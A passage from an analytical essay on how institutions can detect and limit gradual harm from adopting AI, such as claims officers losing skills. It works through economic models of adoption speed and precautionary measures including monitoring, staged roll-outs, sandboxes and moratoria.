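The sophisticated signs did about as well as guessing or worse, and a simple fall in temperature did slightly better. Proverbio and colleagues also tried a trigger that fired when the downward trend in temperature stayed strong for five days. With daily data, it fired for all five healthy hives but only three of the five that collapsed. With more frequent readings, it fired for all ten. Ten hives are too few to give precise scores, but they show why a comparison group matters. Someone who studied only the collapsing hives would have seen rising variance in many of them and might have thought the method worked.

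Social systems are probably harder still. Many social statistics appear once a month or once a year, so 1,600 readings could take more than a century to collect. Fast change can also reduce the warning, and AI companies release new models every few months. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) describes a laboratory device in which heat can drive sound into violent oscillations, and finds that the faster the experimenters changed the conditions, the less warning they got. *Network resilience* (2020) explains that when people and an environment affect each other, human responses can partly weaken the warning signs, and that the same signs may precede either a collapse or a rescue. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) points out that some sudden changes give no warning at all.

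These statistics would miss the danger at the agency. Its AI system handles disturbances well right up to the outage, so the backlog would return to normal as quickly after change 26 as before. The 60% threshold matters only when the system is off. But the theory also suggests a more direct test, disturbing a system slightly and timing its recovery. The agency's practice week without AI could serve as that test if somebody recorded how long staff took to clear the backlog.

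### Signs that an institution is losing its capacity

Choosing an indicator is hardest for whole governments, where nobody can plant errors in a budget. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* proposes five signs that people are losing the ability to question what AI systems recommend. An auditor could try to record all five, but each could appear for a harmless or unrelated reason.

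| Proposed sign | Another reason it might appear |
|---|---|
| People's decisions take longer and longer compared with AI's | The AI systems became faster |
| Experts who work on prevention have spent less time in their jobs | The institution has just hired many new experts |
| Institutions coordinate less without AI | People could still do it but seldom need to |
| People challenge fewer AI recommendations | The AI systems make fewer mistakes |
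| Policy drifts from what the public has endorsed | Politicians broke their promises |

The number of challenges can be misleading in this way, because it falls both when the system improves and when officers miss more of its mistakes. Suppose that an AI system makes 100 mistakes in every 1,000 claims, and officers challenge 90 of them. A year later they challenge only 45. The system may now make 50 mistakes, of which officers still catch 90%, or it may still make 100, of which they catch only 45%. Planted errors would show which is true, because the agency knows how many it planted and can measure the share that officers catch.

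The paper also offers a mathematical model of how fast capacity disappears, which an official might hope to use to set a trigger. In its main version, capacity each year equals the previous year's capacity multiplied by

1 − 0.08D − 0.09U

where D is the share of decisions that people delegate to AI, and U is 1 if they leave their own capacity unused and 0 if they use it. An institution that delegated everything and never practised would lose 17% of its remaining capacity a year and have about 9% left after 13 years.

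The model has no term for rebuilding capacity, so training and recruitment cannot raise it, and the model predicts decline wherever delegation continues. Capacity therefore falls past the point of no return under all three sets of assumptions the paper tries, though the paper treats this result as reassuring. The printed equation also cannot produce the recovery that the paper reports under a thorough redesign of institutions. The point of no return comes after anywhere from 8 to 50 years depending on the assumptions, which is too wide a range to plan around.

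The evidence behind the numbers is also weak. To support its figure for loss through disuse, the paper cites research that supposedly found people losing 10% to 20% of complex cognitive skills per month, but the source it gives is an article about short-term memory, *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. As a historical check, the paper states that US government spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007, about 86% of all federal spending, to $92 billion in 2024. Total federal spending in 2007 was about $2.7 trillion, so $150 billion would have been closer to 5%. The paper states that its estimates are uncertain and that it examined only one country. Some of the warning signs it proposes are still worth recording, particularly how long experts stay, but the model is no reason to expect a crisis in any particular year.

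### How far ahead foresight can reach

An institution has to choose what to measure before it adopts AI, so it must have some idea of what could go wrong. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that people can foresee this up to what he calls the technological horizon. Within that horizon are the futures people can reasonably understand from what they now know about AI and the society that will use it. He advises researchers to ask which features of a plausible system would make a particular harm more likely, given today's laws, companies and habits, rather than try to predict how everything will turn out.

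Lazar's best example is discrimination by software that helps make decisions about people. Researchers warned early that such software would reproduce biases, and showed how to test for them. The damage has been smaller than readers of the early literature might have feared, and Lazar credits the warnings. He may be right, but he does not estimate what would have happened without them, and the fears could also have been exaggerated. The example does show that a forecast without a date or a probability can be useful, as long as people can use it to decide what to test.

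Forecasts may become unreliable sooner for incremental risk than for a single new product. Lazar's method works best when society stays much the same while one technology changes. That is a fair assumption for the agency's first few changes. By change 30, the agency has different staff, and if other offices have made similar changes, the courts and charities that used to catch its mistakes may have changed too. A forecast from the first year would describe a society that no longer exists. The agency could instead forecast only a few changes ahead and revise the forecast each year, while keeping the original baseline.

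Lazar is more optimistic. He thinks that even AI that transforms every part of society probably lies within the horizon, because it will resemble current systems, existing companies will build it, and society's main structures are fairly stable. He accepts that reasonable experts disagree. If the sceptics are right, institutions should put less effort into predicting particular harms and more into general abilities that would help in many futures, such as keeping people who can do the work unaided.

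### Common measures and private lives

*The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* (Esmer and Ozel, November 2026) argues for a standardised and independently verified system to track AI's harms. Common standards would help agencies find a shared decline sooner. In the worked example, ten agencies that each ran 1,000 tests a year separately would each wait about four years for a reliable finding. If they used the same test and pooled their results, they would have 10,000 tests a year and could find the decline by the second round. Pooling would hide a problem that affected only one agency, so each would still need its own figures.

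Independent verification would help because the people who hold the data often have a stake in what the data show, as the makers of leaded petrol did. An agency that has promised savings, or a company that sells the AI system, has a similar reason not to look closely for harm. But if a common standard had every agency track the same five measures, they could all miss the same harm, and they would all have the same reason to improve their scores. A standard that set the method but let each agency choose some of its indicators would reduce that risk.

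Finding gradual harm in private life is harder because the evidence is in people's conversations. Sharma and colleagues could not test whether risky conversations build on each other. To find out, a company would have to link what the same person said about their marriage, health and work over months. Li and colleagues warn that concern about long-term harm must not become an excuse for unlimited surveillance. They want monitors to obtain consent, collect as little data as possible, delete it soon and keep it secure. Surveillance is also one of the harms in Kasirzadeh's scenario, so monitoring without these limits could add to the harm it is meant to detect.

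Monitoring individuals also produces many mistakes when the harm is rare. Suppose one user in 1,000 is in a harmful pattern, and a detector catches 90% of these users but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 900 people correctly and 9,990 wrongly, so about 92% of its flags would be mistakes. That might be acceptable if the assistant responded to a flag with a gentle question, but if the company restricted accounts or called relatives, it would wrong thousands of people to help at most 900.

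Institutions can learn much of what they need to know without monitoring individuals. A study of a few thousand volunteers can show whether a chatbot makes people lonelier, and the company can then change the chatbot for everybody. The agency needs only the overall share of planted errors that its officers catch. It can replace officers' names with codes, which still let it account for the similarity among results from the same officer. It can also promise not to use the scores in decisions about pay or dismissal, which gives officers who trust the promise less reason to cheat on the test.

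## Whether waiting or use teaches more about harm

Measuring a gradual harm can take years, and in the meantime somebody has to decide how widely to use AI. Economists have given opposite advice, largely because they disagree about how people find out that a technology is harmful. Some assume learning by waiting, in which time, testing and research reveal harms whatever the level of use, so a slow start limits the damage without delaying discovery. Others assume learning by use, in which people discover harms only by deploying the technology, so a slow start also delays discovery.

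### Acemoglu and Lensman's case for waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, divide an economy into many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows whether the new technology will lead to a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses. If it does, every sector that uses it suffers damage and wants to switch back, but some sectors can't. Slightly rearranged, their condition for a sector to adopt is

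αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ / (ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)Qₙ / (ρ − gₙ)]

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Qₒ, Qₙ | Quality of the old and the new technology | 1 and 1.2 |
| α | How well the new technology suits the sector | 1 |
| δ | Yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of Qₙ | 1.5 |
| μ | Current belief that a disaster will ever happen | 0.2 |
| λ | Yearly rate at which the disaster arrives, if there is to be one | 0.05 |
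| η | Probability that the sector cannot switch back | 0.5 or 0.25 |
| ρ | Discount rate | 0.05 |
| gₒ, gₙ | Yearly growth in the quality of the old and the new technology | 0.02 and 0.03 |

The left side is what the sector gains this year from the new technology. On the right, μλη is the chance per year that a disaster arrives and the sector is stuck. The term in brackets is what a stuck sector loses each year, which is the output it could have had from the old technology plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output. Dividing by the discount rate minus the growth rate converts this growing yearly loss into a present value.

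In the example, the gain is 0.2. The lost output is worth 1/0.03, or about 33, and the excess damage is worth 0.6/0.02, or 30. If the sector has a 50% chance of getting stuck, the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 63.3, or about 0.32, so the sector should wait. At a 25% chance, the expected loss is 0.16, and the sector should adopt now. The two cases differ only in how hard it is to go back.

A sector that waits eventually adopts the new technology, because each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely and the technology's lead widens. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the believed probability of a disaster, μ, falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). From 20%, it drops to about 16% after five years, 13% after ten and 8% after twenty. In the example, the sector with a 50% chance of getting stuck should adopt after a little over five years.

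This is why the best adoption path for the whole economy is gradual. Sectors where a disaster would do little damage adopt first, and more dangerous ones follow as people grow more confident. Adoption usually starts slowly and speeds up later.

Faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt more slowly. Suppose the new technology improves by 4% a year instead of 3%. For the sector with a 25% chance of getting stuck, the excess damage is worth 60 instead of 30, and the expected loss rises from 0.16 to 0.23. The sector should then wait for about a year instead of adopting at once. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so the possible harm grows with the benefits. Fast growth also puts most of the benefits in the distant future, where a short delay hardly affects them. Faster progress is a reason to wait only if the damage exceeds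 what the new technology produces. Otherwise it is a reason to adopt sooner. Even with large damages, the new technology's growing lead over the old one can speed up adoption in the early years.

Their quantitative illustration assumes an initial 20% chance of disaster. This is twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because it also covers less severe misuses. If a disaster is going to happen, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using AI then cannot switch back to the old technology, and damages range from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

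Those numbers depend heavily on the distant future. The discount rate in the illustration is 4%, only 0.2 points above the faster growth rate. A permanent loss that starts at 1 a year and grows with the technology therefore has a present value of 500 in the faster case and 71 in the slower one, and half of the 500 comes from losses more than 340 years away. An official who doubted that anyone could predict losses that far ahead would have much less reason to wait the extra 20 years. Acemoglu and Lensman advise caution in interpreting their conclusions and say the values are hugely uncertain.

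Private firms would adopt too soon by this standard, because they bear only part of the damage. If a firm in the example bore damage of 1 and the other 0.5 fell on everyone else, its own expected loss would be 0.17 even with a 50% chance of getting stuck. It would adopt immediately, although waiting five years would be better for society.

### Gans's case for use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the number of sectors using the technology does not affect whether or when a disaster arrives. They defend this simplification by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and thinks it unrealistic for many of AI's harms. Economic Policy's summary of his argument, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*,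 lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers among the harms that are hard to assess without real deployment.

His own model has two periods. In the first, a regulator chooses the share x of possible users who adopt AI. Each unit of use brings a benefit b and, if AI is harmful, also does damage d. The regulator believes AI is harmful with probability μ. If it is, the regulator finds out before the second period with probability x, so the regulator always finds out if all possible users adopt AI and never does if none adopt it.

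Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 4, and the regulator multiplies second-period results by a discount factor β of 0.9. If adoption is reversible, a regulator who discovers harm stops all use. When silence would lead to full use in the second period, the expected payoff is

x(b − μd) + β[(1 − μx)b − μ(1 − x)d]

With a 20% chance of harm, full adoption at the start yields 0.2 in the first period and 0.9 × 0.8 in the second, a total of 0.92. Starting in the second period yields only 0.18. With a 30% chance, full adoption loses 0.2 in the first period, because the expected damage of 1.2 exceeds the benefit. But the regulator then knows for certain whether to continue, which is worth 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63. The net gain is 0.43, compared with zero from staying out. Early use is worth its expected loss until the chance of harm reaches (1 + β)b/(d + βb), or about 39%.

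If adoption is irreversible, a regulator who discovers harm can stop further use but can't undo the existing use. The payoff becomes

(x + β)(b − μd) + βμ(d − b)x(1 − x)

The last term is the value of learning. It contains x because use produces the knowledge, and 1 − x because the knowledge can only protect people who haven't adopted yet. Learning is therefore worth nothing when nobody uses AI, and nothing when everybody does. The best share is

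x = 1/2 + (b − μd) / [2βμ(d − b)]

as long as this lies between 0 and 1 and beats staying out. With a 20% chance of harm, it is about 69%. With a 30% chance, the formula gives 38%, but that would lose 0.07 overall, so the regulator should allow no adoption at all. The switch to no adoption comes at about 29%.

These figures come from maximising the payoffs directly, because two formulas printed in the January 2024 draft do not follow from those payoffs. One puts the cut-off for reversible adoption at a 61% chance of harm instead of 39%. Full adoption at a 50% chance of harm would meet that cut-off but lose 0.55. The other formula puts the best share for irreversible adoption at 94% instead of 69%. The mistakes do not affect the general argument. According to the abstract of the published version (Gans, 2025), learning by use generally favours faster adoption, particularly if adoption is reversible.

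### Changing only the way people learn

The two models differ in more than their theory of learning, so their opposite advice could have several causes. To isolate the effect of that theory, Gans puts learning by waiting into his own model and keeps everything else the same. Suppose that one period of research would uncover a harm 70% of the time, whether or not anyone used AI.

| Chance of harm | Reversible? | Best first-period adoption if people learn by use | Best first-period adoption if people learn by waiting |
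|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | No | 69% | None |
| 30% | Yes | 100% | None |
| 30% | No | None | None |

Everybody should adopt when harm is unlikely and easy to reverse, and nobody should when it is more likely and permanent. In the other two of the four cases, which fall between these, the advice depends on whether people learn about harm by waiting or through use. With a 20% chance of permanent harm, for example, the regulator has good reason to wait if research succeeds 70% of the time, but would do better to allow full adoption at once if it succeeds less than 37% of the time.

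Even in Gans's model, the prospect of learning by use can justify slower adoption. With a 20% chance of permanent harm, full adoption would be best if the regulator could never learn anything, because the expected benefit is positive. The prospect of learning lowers the best share of adoption to 69%. With a 27% chance, it instead raises the best share from zero to about 45%.

The choice between the theories is less stark for a single agency, because if other agencies already use AI, it can wait and learn from their experience. From its own point of view, time alone does reveal harm. But if every agency waited for the others, none would find out how AI affects claims officers.

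### When silence is weak evidence

In both models, seeing no harm is evidence that AI is safe, but the strength of that evidence differs greatly. In Gans's model, one period of full use without any sign of harm proves that AI is safe. That assumption is much too strong for a harm that builds up slowly.

Suppose a harm takes 20 years on average to become visible, and is equally likely to appear in any year if it hasn't yet. After five years of full use, the chance that it would have appeared is only 22%. A regulator who began with a 30% belief in harm, and saw none for five years, should still put the chance of harm at 25%. In Gans's model, the chance of harm would have fallen to zero.

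That difference can reverse his advice. In the reversible case with a 30% chance of harm, early use was worth its expected loss of 0.2 because of what people learned from it. If everything else stays the same, this holds only if the harm from a harmful system has at least a 47% chance of becoming apparent within the first period. If that period is five years, the average delay before the harm becomes apparent would have to be under about eight years.

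In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, Liski and Salanié (2026) model a planner who raises some quantity, such as the amount of greenhouse gas in the air, without knowing where a dangerous threshold lies. Crossing it triggers a catastrophe that arrives only later, so one may already be on its way. They point out that earlier models with unknown thresholds assume the planner learns instantly whether the threshold has been crossed, so a planner who has seen no catastrophe can be sure of not having crossed it.

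They use the term "legacy of the past" for the probability that earlier steps have already triggered a catastrophe, given that none has occurred. For one step that had a probability p of triggering it, t years ago, with an average delay of D years, the legacy is

pe^(−t/D) / (1 − p + pe^(−t/D))

When there are several changes, each one adds less to the chance of hidden harm the longer it has been in place without visible harm. Suppose the housing-benefit agency makes ten changes, each with a 2% chance of starting a hidden decline that takes ten years on average to become visible, and nobody has seen any harm so far.

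| When the agency made its ten changes | Chance that a decline is under way |
|---|---|
| All of them today | 20% |
| One a year, the latest today | 14% |
| All of them ten years ago | 8% |

Someone who looked only at the present could not tell the rows apart, because the agency in each has the same ten changes and the same clean record. That record is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an institution that adopted AI quickly and recently than for one that adopted it long ago.

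Real harms may take even longer to show than this arithmetic implies, because it assumes that every year without visible harm is equally informative. If the agency's experienced officers can cover for everyone else until they retire in ten years, nine years without visible harm are almost no evidence about what will happen when they leave.

Liski and Salanié show that the best response to a high legacy, meaning a high chance that harm is already coming, depends on whether people can still reduce the damage. If they can do little, a higher legacy makes more use sensible, because they may as well enjoy the benefits while these last. If preparation would help a lot, they should cut back first and expand again later if nothing happens. The delay before harm appears also favours use, because it pushes the damage into the future. The agency is in the second case, because retraining officers would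 greatly reduce the damage from an outage. It could pause its hand-overs for a few years, rebuild its staff's skills and then resume.

### Reversibility that wears away

Gans treats adoption as either reversible or not. Acemoglu and Lensman give each sector a fixed probability of getting stuck, so in their model a sector that has used AI for 20 years is no more likely to be stuck than one that started last month. But if a harm takes years of use to appear, staff may meanwhile lose the skills they need to go back to working without AI.

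*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models people who each work with or without AI and tend to copy whoever seems to be doing better. Skill grows with unaided practice and fades with reliance on AI. If an expert's unaided work is worth 1, a population of experts takes up AI only when work done with it is worth more than 1. Once everyone relies on AI, they go back only if the value of that work falls below a much lower level, 0.32 in one of the paper's main examples. Anyone who stops using AI starts with almost no skill, does worse than everyone else for a while, and may return to AI before recovering.

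Between 0.32 and 1, a population can therefore stay with AI even though experts working unaided would do better. A temporary advantage for AI, such as a period of low prices, can be enough to cause this. The return level depends on how fast people relearn a skill, not on how fast they lose it. When Lambiotte doubles the speed of relearning, the return level rises from 0.32 to 0.49, which makes it easier to go back to unaided work.

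The people in this model copy colleagues without considering how well they would do themselves after switching, whereas a manager could look ahead and pay officers to retrain through the bad months. The evidence that people lose skills this way is also mixed, as the colonoscopy studies showed. Still, if the mechanism is real, it weakens the case for learning by use, because adoption may be irreversible by the time a harm is found.

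Loss of skills complicates the waiting model too. The sector with a 25% chance of getting stuck was right to adopt AI at once. But suppose its staff forget their skills so quickly that the chance reaches 50% after three years. By then the yearly gain will have grown to 0.25, but the expected loss will be 0.30, so the model's condition for using AI no longer holds. The case for using AI therefore depends on whether confidence in the technology grows faster than the ability to stop using it declines.

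### How much a small trial can reveal

Another of Gans's assumptions favours wide use. In his model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of people who use AI, so a trial on 10% of people would have a 90% chance of missing it. In medicine, by contrast, a trial with a few thousand patients can reveal a common side effect before millions take the drug.

If a 10% trial were certain to reveal any harm, it would be the best choice in three of the four cases, given the same benefit and damage as before.

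| Chance of harm | Reversible? | Payoff from a 10% trial | Best payoff in Gans's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Yes | 0.74 | 0.92, from full adoption |
| 20% | No | 0.69 | 0.43, from 69% adoption |
| 30% | Yes | 0.61 | 0.43, from full adoption |
| 30% | No | 0.53 | 0, from no adoption |

Full adoption is still the best choice when harm is unlikely and reversible, because a trial would only delay the benefits. In the last row, a regulator who should otherwise have avoided AI gains a good deal by trying it on a small scale.

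Gans's public advice is closer to these results than to his model. In a newspaper commentary, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he rejected a pause but called for more small-scale experiments and for ways to make adoption easier to reverse. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) likewise have a regulator choose first between immediate release and a limited experiment, and then between release and withdrawal.

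Firms may have their own reasons to start small. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that can deploy AI fully, run a pilot or wait. If the system it installs today would benefit little from future improvements, faster progress makes full deployment less attractive and experiments more valuable. This supports Acemoglu and Lensman's result about rapid progress without assuming any disaster. But the firm is trying to learn what AI can do for its own business, which gives it no reason to look for harm to anyone else.

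Small trials also miss effects that exist only at scale. If ten firms stopped hiring juniors, the trial would find no harm because the applicants would go to other firms, but they couldn't do that if every firm stopped.

### Harms that need both wide use and time

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning in one model. A regulator can learn from a wider rollout and from the passage of time, and neither necessarily replaces the other. A side effect might appear only after wide use has gone on for long enough, so a regulator could miss it even after seeing the results of wide but brief use and of narrow but long use. This model fits gradual institutional harm better than either earlier one. Regulators can't learn what AI does to claims officers by waiting if no office uses it, and even if every office adopts it this year, they won't know next year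 what ten years of use will do.

They assume that a technology's scale can never be reduced, and that the company behind it knows more than the regulator and cares too little about harm to others. They propose a cap on how far the technology may expand in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. They prove that this "adaptive speed limit" gives the best guaranteed result whatever the company privately knows. The limit prevents a company from expanding faster than the regulator allows. If a company chooses to expand more slowly, it does so to keep its options open, which also benefits society because society has even more to lose.

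The proof doesn't establish where the limit should be, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set it and how anyone would enforce it. They also suggest that the 2023 call for a six-month pause on training more powerful AI now looks premature, since such systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from them. That is a fair point about harms that would have appeared quickly. But if a harm takes 20 years on average to become visible, three years without seeing it would lower a 20% belief that it exists only to about 18%.

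What people learn can also lose value as AI improves, a possibility that *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) includes in its analysis of when to do safety research. If half of that knowledge stays useful after each step up in capability, an eighth is left after three steps. Stronger AI can also make safety research more productive, so it isn't always best to learn everything first. But putting research off leaves people unprotected against the earlier systems.

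### Data that could settle the question

An experiment could show which theory fits a particular harm. Suppose a government gave the same AI system to 10 benefit offices for six years and to another 60 offices for one year, and kept a third group without it. Both groups with AI would have 60 office-years of use. A harm that depends on the amount of use should be about as visible in both, while one that depends on how long the same staff rely on AI should appear only in the 10 offices. If laboratory tests had already predicted the result, the government could have learned it without using the system in any office.

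The government would also need to know how quickly the effects of using the system become harder to reverse. It could withdraw the system from randomly chosen groups of officers after one, three and five years, and measure how long each group took to become as good at catching planted errors as it was before using the system. If officers recovered within a few weeks even after five years of use, the case for learning by use would be much stronger. If recovery took longer with each additional year of use, the government would have to find harm early or lose the chance to act on it.

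Existing evidence suggests that whether waiting or use teaches more depends on the harm. The effects of flattering chatbots showed up within three weeks among fewer than 1,400 people, so researchers can find that sort of harm with little use and little waiting. The gap in young Americans' employment became visible only after many firms had adopted AI, and it was still widening more than three years after ChatGPT's release. No study has followed an institution long enough to show how slowly its skills decline.

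By the end of a six-year experiment, the offices would very likely have replaced the system they started with, so findings about that system's errors would be out of date. But findings about how quickly officers forget how to judge a claim, and how long they take to relearn it, would probably hold for the next system too.

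## Precautions that leave room for benefits

Officials have to decide how offices should use AI while a six-year experiment runs, and they have options between banning it and ignoring the risk. *The PP and innovation*, a chapter from the OECD, which advises governments on policy, reports the criticism that the precautionary principle paralyses decisions, especially when officials use it to answer yes or no. The chapter recommends asking how, and under which conditions, people should use a technology.

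### The European Commission's six criteria

In February 2000 the European Commission published guidelines for precautionary measures, partly to stop governments from using precaution as disguised protectionism. The *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* covers the environment and the health of people, animals and plants. It doesn't cover the loss of skills in a benefit office, but officials could apply the guidelines' six criteria to that too. In the table, the harm is that claims officers gradually lose the ability to judge a claim without AI.

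| Criterion | What it means | What the housing-benefit agency might do |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | The measure fits the chosen level of protection and does not aim for zero risk | Keep officers able to catch 85% of planted errors, without making them check every claim |
| Non-discrimination | Comparable situations get the same treatment | Apply the same standard to offices whose staff rely on older software |
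| Consistency | The measure resembles those in similar areas where the evidence is complete | Model the yearly practice week on existing drills for power cuts |
| Costs and benefits | Officials compare acting with not acting, in the short and long term | Weigh a week of slower decisions against the risk of unpaid claims in an outage |
| Review | Officials revise the measure as evidence improves | Drop the practice week if offices without one keep their skills |
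| Burden of evidence | Officials may decide who has to produce the missing evidence | Have the supplier pay for tests of officers' skills before the next hand-over |

"Consistency" here means something different from Steel's test, which asks whether a precaution would fail its own standard of evidence.

The Commission wants officials to consider delayed risks as well as immediate ones. If an effect will take ten or twenty years to appear, they may be able to reduce it only at the time of exposure. This reasoning is strongest for a poison that stays in the body. It is weaker for lost skills, because the agency could retrain its officers later, as long as somebody still knew how to teach them.

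The last criterion is milder than the Wingspread text. The Commission accepts that a government may sometimes require a producer to show that a product is safe, but not as a general rule. For incremental risk, the supplier could not produce all the evidence even if required to. It can test its own system, but it knows little about the agency's other 29 changes, so the agency would have to assess the whole series itself.

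### Monitoring duties

A duty to monitor costs the least of the usual measures. A programme of 10,000 planted errors a year would need roughly one full-time employee at the agency. Monitoring can reveal effects that add up or compound, because both produce a trend. It gives less protection against a threshold whose position is unknown.

Medicine shows that the kind of monitoring needed depends on the harm. American regulators licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus, in August 1998. By July 1999 doctors had reported 15 infants with a blocked bowel, and health officials told doctors to stop giving the vaccine. The manufacturer withdrew it that October. Doctors' reports worked less well for the painkiller Vioxx, which went on sale in 1999 and raised the risk of heart attacks. Heart attacks are so common that a doctor who saw one could not tell whether the drug had caused it. Tens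 of millions of people had taken Vioxx by the time the manufacturer withdrew it in 2004, after a randomised trial confirmed the danger.

Gradual AI harm is more like the Vioxx case. Officers missed some errors before AI arrived, so the agency cannot tell from one more missed error whether they are getting worse at catching them. Requiring reports of bad events would probably not reveal such a decline, but requiring a comparison of offices with and without AI could.

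Monitoring can also fail because the technology changes too quickly. The OECD chapter cites a European Environment Agency warning that companies may have modified a technology by the time clear evidence of harm arrives, and can then claim again that it is safe. An AI company could make that claim after every new model. The agency using the AI can partly avoid this problem by testing its officers, who stay in their jobs longer than any model stays in use.

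### Preserved skills and fallback procedures

A practice week takes about 2% of the agency's working year, and claimants wait longer for decisions during it. In return, it protects the agency from crossing a threshold. If the agency always has enough trained staff to cover 60% of claims, it can survive an outage whether the effects of its earlier changes added up or compounded.

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company, had to rely on its fallback procedures in March 2019, when criminals locked its computers and demanded a ransom. The company refused to pay and ran many of its plants by hand. Older employees who remembered the paper methods helped, and some came back from retirement. The worst-affected division ran at about half its normal output in the first week. The attack cost tens of millions of dollars, but the company kept supplying customers.

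The case supports keeping people who can do the work unaided, but it also shows how a fallback can disappear. Much of the company's fallback depended on what its older workers happened to remember. An organisation that writes a procedure but never practises it may find ten years later that nobody can follow it.

### A staged roll-out in 100 offices

In staged deployment, an organisation extends a system in steps and checks the results of each step before taking the next. If the system causes harm that adds up or compounds, this limits how many offices are affected before anyone finds it.

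Suppose a government has 100 benefit offices, and an AI system would save each of them 1 million a year. The government could introduce the system in all of them at once, or in 10 in the first year, 40 in the second and all 100 in the third. If the system is harmless, the slower plan gives up 90 million in savings in the first year and 60 million in the second, a total of 150 million.

Now suppose that the system is harmful. Its damage cancels the savings, and each office that has used it must spend 20 million on repairs, such as retraining staff. If the first stage reveals the harm after a year, the other 90 offices avoid that expense, which saves 1.8 billion. Let p be the chance that the system is harmful and q the chance that the first stage reveals a harm that exists. Staging pays when

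p × q × 1,800 > (1 − p) × 150

which means that p must exceed 150 / (150 + 1,800q).

| Repair cost per office | Chance that the first stage reveals the harm | Staging pays if the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 100% | 8% |
| 20 million | 50% | 14% |
| 20 million | 5% | 63% |
| 2 million | 100% | 45% |

The harm in the third row takes an average of 20 years to become visible, so the first year has only about a 5% chance of revealing it, and staging is hardly worth the delay. Keeping the system in 10 offices for five years would raise that chance to about 22%, but it would also forgo 510 million, so staging would still be worthwhile only if the chance of harm exceeded 56%. A better test would help more than a longer first stage. If planted errors gave the first stage an even chance of revealing the decline within a year, staging would again be worthwhile if the chance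 of harm exceeded 14%. These figures count only what the government learns from the first stage, so they slightly understate the value of staging.

The last row shows that staging is much less useful for a harm that offices can repair cheaply. The government should also choose the first 10 offices at random. Offices that volunteer may be better managed than the rest and able to handle problems that other offices could not.

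Britain introduced Universal Credit, which merged six benefits into one, in stages from April 2013. In 2017 about a quarter of new claimants did not receive their full payment on time. Most of the people who would eventually move to the new benefit were still on the old ones when the government removed a seven-day waiting period, so staging spared many people some of the harm. But in 2018 the national auditors concluded that going back to the old benefits would be complex and expensive, and that the government had no practical alternative to carrying on. The early stages had removed much of the government's freedom to stop, which staging was supposed to protect.

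Like any small trial, staging misses effects that appear only at scale. The OECD chapter imagines a regulator with modern scientific knowledge deciding whether to allow the first steam engines, and suggests small pilots and periodic reviews as alternatives to a ban. Pilots would have revealed exploding boilers and smoke, but not global warming, which depends on total emissions over many decades. Only the periodic reviews could have helped with global warming, the largest harm.

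### Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a new product under a regulator's supervision, usually for a limited time and with few customers. The main drawbacks are the demand on supervisors' time and a delay of some months.

Britain's financial regulator opened an early regulatory sandbox in 2016. It reported the next year that about 90% of the firms in the first group that had finished testing were going on to a wider launch. That is good for the firms and perhaps for their customers, but it does not show how much harm the tests prevented. A regulator that measures its sandbox by the number of launches also has a reason not to look for slow harm.

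Sandboxes help least with harms that build up gradually. They can reveal a defect in one product, or an effect that compounds within a few months. But a six-month test cannot show how ten years of use will affect an office's staff, and testing products separately cannot show how their effects combine.

A test of a whole office would come closer. According to EconoTimes' *EU Advisers Urge Commission to Build AI Roles and Sandboxes* (2026), an expert group recommended in October that the European Commission run sandbox pilots in two or three of its departments by the end of 2027. The Commission could design these pilots to measure what happens to civil servants' work as well as whether the software functions.

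### Limits by sector

Limiting how one sector uses a technology suits harms that add up across many users, because it reduces the total harm. Denmark set such a limit on antibiotics, which farmers used to feed in small doses to healthy animals to make them grow faster. No single farm did much damage, but together the farms helped spread bacteria that the drugs could not kill.

Denmark banned one of these drugs, avoparcin, in 1995, and by early 2000 its farmers had stopped using any antibiotics to promote growth. Avoparcin is closely related to vancomycin, an important hospital drug. In Danish chickens, the share of samples of one common gut bacterium that resisted vancomycin fell from 73% in 1995 to 6% in 2000. Pig farmers then had more sick piglets and used more antibiotics to treat them, but total antibiotic use on Danish farms still fell by about half.

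The Danish limit worked because it covered every farm and still allowed the most valuable use, treating sick animals. An equivalent rule for AI might let it approve straightforward claims but require a person to make the final decision to refuse a benefit. This would cost more each year than a practice week. It would fail if officers signed whatever the system recommended, because the agency would then be paying them for decisions the system was making.

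### Moratoria

A moratorium stops an activity altogether for a time. This halts every form of accumulation, but people also lose all the activity's benefits while it lasts. The accumulation starts again afterwards unless they have used the time to learn or prepare.

Biologists used a temporary pause successfully in the 1970s. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced the pause with safety rules that required stricter containment for riskier experiments. The American government issued its own guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them, as the feared dangers did not appear.

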